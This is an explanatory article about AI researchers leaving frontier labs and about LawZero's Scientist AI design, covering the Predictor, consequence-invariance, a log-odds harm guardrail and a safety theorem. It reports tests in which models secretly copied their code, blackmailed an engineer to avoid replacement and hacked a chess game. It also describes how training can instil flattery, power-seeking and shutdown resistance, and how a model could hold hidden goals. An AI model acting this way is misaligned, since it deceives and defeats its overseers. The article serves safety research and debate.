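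Jacob Coxon signed the statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned about six weeks later. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. In his resignation post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Huxiu reports that when Coxon started, the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. Later he became frightened of the models he expected to train next.

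According to Nolan, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is close to Bengio's description of himself in 2019. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. Two of his colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

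If Marks is right, ignorance and denial cannot explain why Anthropic's senior staff stay in their jobs. The staff may still be biased about whether their own presence helps.

### The October letter and the case for staying

A month after Coxon resigned, Bengio published his open letter in the AI publication Transformer. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He wrote that he was not judging anyone who stayed, and acknowledged that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change.

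He answers that safety work inside the companies is "not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He says the chief executives talk about the danger but have not done enough about it, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it will use the technology morally. He thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely.

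Bengio quotes Coxon on why others stay. Coxon told TIME of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race as a fact and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Bengio replies that they have a choice.

Bengio also has an interest in whether researchers switch, because LawZero needs staff. He writes that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you". His interest does not make the argument wrong, but he gives much more evidence that the companies are behaving dangerously than that leaving them would help.

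Whether leaving a company helps depends partly on the researcher's job. A company that loses a capabilities researcher loses some of its ability to build more powerful models, at least until it finds a replacement, but if a safety researcher resigns, the company may build the same models with fewer checks. Safety work can make a model less dangerous without slowing the race. Bengio's appeal to people who "truly prioritize safety" will probably reach many whose departure would remove those checks.

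Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni argue for safety work inside the companies, although OpenAI dismissed all three in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that people who work on safety there "see risks before anyone else", but need outside experts to help address those risks and must be able to work with them without fear. Their dismissal shows how easily an employee can lose the access that Bengio counts as a reason to stay.

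Even critics of Anthropic see some benefits to working there. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence" and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh credits it with useful alignment research and with delaying the training of its next frontier model. Zarkesh also says Anthropic moved a substantial number of its capabilities researchers to safety work, so they made the switch Bengio wants without leaving the company.

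Some people have moved in the opposite direction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a charitable funder, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI since 2019, for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He knew the arguments about risk when he joined, so ignorance of them can't explain his move. He later signed the July statement.

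Bengio is right that the companies cannot all be the most responsible. But an employee can justify staying with the weaker claim that a replacement would do the job less carefully, which could be true at several companies at once. That claim is also comfortable to believe and hard to check, so anyone who relies on it should be as suspicious of it as Bengio now is of his own earlier excuses.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, while continuing risks making them part of enormous harm. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while the public cannot see what is happening inside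 the companies, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

Benton was already working on safety, so he changed his employer but not his aim. His new job also depends on people who stay. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI.

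## From changed views to LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio was a university professor with no frontier AI company to leave, so switching to safety research meant finding a new research problem. In *Introducing LawZero*, he dates his new scientific direction to 2023. That year he wrote on his blog about how AI systems might turn against people and how safer ones might work, and in July he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He later chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. When the second edition came out in 2026, he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

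In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world instead of acting in it. They said it could help scientists make discoveries, help researchers build smarter AI more safely, and check the actions that AI agents propose.

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to develop the idea. According to Fortune (2025), it had raised $30 million from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) said that it had a technical team of over 15 researchers and that its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. After a later grant from the Gates Foundation, it had raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

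In January 2026 LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Bengio. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that he wanted the board's help deciding whom to work with and how to share the research.

The largest funding commitment came from governments. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) omits the "up to" and reports that the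 money is for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. If the governments pay the full amount, it will be several times what LawZero had raised from donors by the time of the Gates grant. LawZero would then depend heavily on two governments, although it had wanted to be insulated from government pressure.

### What he kept from his earlier research

Bengio changed the aim of his research but still uses much of his earlier expertise. Scientist AI draws on his work on system 2 abilities by combining fast guesses with slower reasoning in explicit steps. It also relies on Bayesian methods. A 2022 paper he co-wrote on using these methods to learn cause and effect describes an early implementation of part of the design.

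Bengio writes that AI research, and his own in particular, had long taken human intelligence as its model, including the human capacity to pursue goals. He has given up that model and now wants intelligence without the goals. A researcher who specialises in training agents would find the same switch harder because they would have less to carry over.

### Where unintended goals come from

Companies train today's leading models in two stages, and Bengio thinks both can create goals that nobody intended. In the first, a model learns to imitate human writing. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that the people who wrote the text had their own goals, so a model that reproduces their patterns may reproduce their goals too. Self-preservation, for example, is a common theme in human writing.

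The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The developer rewards correct answers, finished tasks and answers that human raters like. Raters often prefer flattery to the truth, so a model can learn to flatter. It may also come to seek control or resist being switched off because doing so helps it achieve its other goals, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

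When he launched LawZero, Bengio cited tests in which one model secretly copied its code to where its replacement would run, another chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and a third hacked a chess game it was losing. The tests show that such behaviour occurs, but not how much of it comes from imitation and how much from rewards. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses.

On 2 July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a design meant to remove both causes. The design centres on the Predictor, a model that takes a question and returns a probability.

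### Recording claims as claims

LawZero wants to relabel the training data to avoid imitation. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a "communication act", meaning that someone said it, with the source and date attached. Even a scientific theory is recorded as a claim by scientists.

Bengio and colleagues give an example from the Flat Earth Society, which states on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset would correctly record that the society stated this in 2025. The Predictor should give the claim itself a probability close to zero because it conflicts with most of the other data. An ordinary language model trained on the same page learns to produce similar text.

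Outside mathematics and science, very few records would count as facts, so the Predictor might never learn what a plain factual statement means in everyday subjects. The proposed solution is to require training to consider "x is true" as one possible explanation whenever the data record that someone claimed x. A single fact, such as a chemical having a certain property, can explain reports by many people in many places, so a theory that includes it is simpler than one that explains each report separately.

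But many people can also say the same thing because it is a popular myth. The Predictor could tell a myth from a true claim only if other evidence bears on the question. Bengio and colleagues treat this part of the argument as an assumption that researchers should test.

### What the Predictor calculates

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the Predictor with the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which it might assign a probability of 0.05. In the paper's notation, Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability that y is true, given x. It should come as close as possible to

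Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and it favours simpler theories. Updating it on Dₙ, the dataset of n labelled records, gives Pₙ, the Bayesian posterior. This is the same averaging that Bengio recommends to researchers who disagree about AI risk, applied to theories of how the world works.

No computer can do the full calculation, because there are far too many possible theories. The Predictor can give a quick estimate, which Bengio and colleagues compare to system 1 thinking. For a slower, system 2 answer, a second component called the Explainer generates statements that might help, such as a proof sketch when the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true. The Predictor estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. People can read the statements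 as an explanation of the answer.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of its computing power, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if it can influence what it forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game, making the prediction come true.

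The design therefore requires "consequence-invariance", which means that training must never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may not choose between two versions by comparing what happened after release, since that would also favour versions with certain effects. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. If those effects later occur, developers may add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run.

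The mathematical definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. For example, a number might go up or down by one at each step, with a published forecast of "up" making "up" more likely. If the two directions were equally likely to begin with, then swapping up and down throughout the example must also swap them in a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor that always steered the number towards +5 would fail, because after the swap it would have to steer towards −5.

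But a Predictor that steered towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the ideal posterior has the symmetry and require the training process to have it too, but concede that outsiders would find this hard to verify from the system's behaviour.

### The guardrail

The Predictor has no preference about whether its answers help someone build a weapon, so LawZero adds a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, both with the answer released and with it withheld. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead.

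As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an AI agent proposes an action that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the action. Other cases, also invented, show how the rule behaves:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision at threshold 1 |
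|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 50% | 70% | 0.8 | Release |

Log-odds are sensitive to changes in small risks, which suits rare catastrophes. Their weakness, shown in the last row, is that the same threshold allows a large increase when the risk is already high. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

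Small risks can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds by 0.5, each would stay below a threshold of 1. But if the increases added together, they would raise a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use, but leaves open how to keep a series of individually acceptable answers within it.

### What the theorem proves

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it would fail if the Predictor consistently underestimated them. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the overall limit. The theorem states that

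probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that could exist before training can be sorted into groups with similar overall error, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it relies heavily on its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is finite, and they argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small. Dangerous Predictors should be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and training should not favour them because it never rewards their effects. Nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. R is especially hard to measure where it matters most, since an untrained network almost never predicts as well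 as a trained one.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even the ideal Predictor may miss it. A separate assumption is that the ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. This case covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but provides no finished method, although the rest of the design depends on those labels.

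### Are dangerous Predictors really rare?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their argument that harmful Predictors would be rare with the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming one user takes 100 wrongly approved replies, so seriously harming 100 users takes 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

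That number is so small because it assumes the errors are independent, but errors often have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors had a single flaw that made them underestimate psychological harm in general, all 10,000 errors could occur in that 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the calculation only gives a sense of scale. They also acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors match the ways Predictors most easily vary. They propose that researchers search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar overall error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

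A hidden goal could be one such common cause. A Predictor might give plausible explanations while something in its network steers the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements feed into the final probability, so a false explanation should usually make the predictions inconsistent, which training penalises. This helps with reasoning the system can put into words, but they concede that the network could also contain beliefs it can't express in language.

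### Competing with agents, and building them

Companies want AI that can write software and run experiments, and a system that only answers questions may be less competitive than one that acts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can be part of a larger system that acts. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, would run searches and use other tools, and the Predictor would estimate the risks. Companies could also keep their own agents and use the Predictor to check them.

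The second option requires less of companies, but they would still have to accept a guardrail that sometimes stops their products from finishing a task. The guardrail must also model a proposed action well enough to predict the harm it would cause. As agents become more capable, this will require a more capable Predictor.

By July 2026, LawZero was describing agents built from the Predictor as a current direction of its research, which may seem to contradict its case against agents. Bengio had already presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), and he repeated the idea in his launch post.

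The reply to the apparent contradiction is that any goals would be in code that people can read, rather than hidden in the network. But readable code can still contain a harmful goal, and a long plan can go wrong even if each step looks acceptable. The theorem does not cover these agents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure they designed it to avoid. LawZero would therefore have to make its agents useful without this kind of training, which companies now use to improve theirs.

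### Cost, time and Bengio's optimism

Critics also argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is very expensive to match. The design makes catching up harder, since the Predictor cannot start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. LawZero would have to train the Predictor from scratch on relabelled data.

Bengio and colleagues argue that relabelling adds information to the data without removing any, so a Predictor could in principle learn as much as a language model with the same data and computing power. They have not tested this. They suggest an experiment that needs fewer resources, which is to train an existing language model further with the new method and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. That would give some evidence about the method, but the resulting model would not be the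 Predictor they describe.

The paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, on whether existing language models can detect changes made to their internal activity, but no test of a trained Predictor.

Bengio has nonetheless become much more hopeful. He told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. His optimism had since risen "by a big margin", and he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking developed at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough, and admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risks share his view. LawZero released its formal safety case almost six months later.

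Bengio is confident that a solution exists, which is consistent with his warning in September that humanity is losing control of AI. He also told Goldman he was increasingly confident that the work could be done "in a reasonable number of years", soon enough to make a difference. In 2023, he forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2028.
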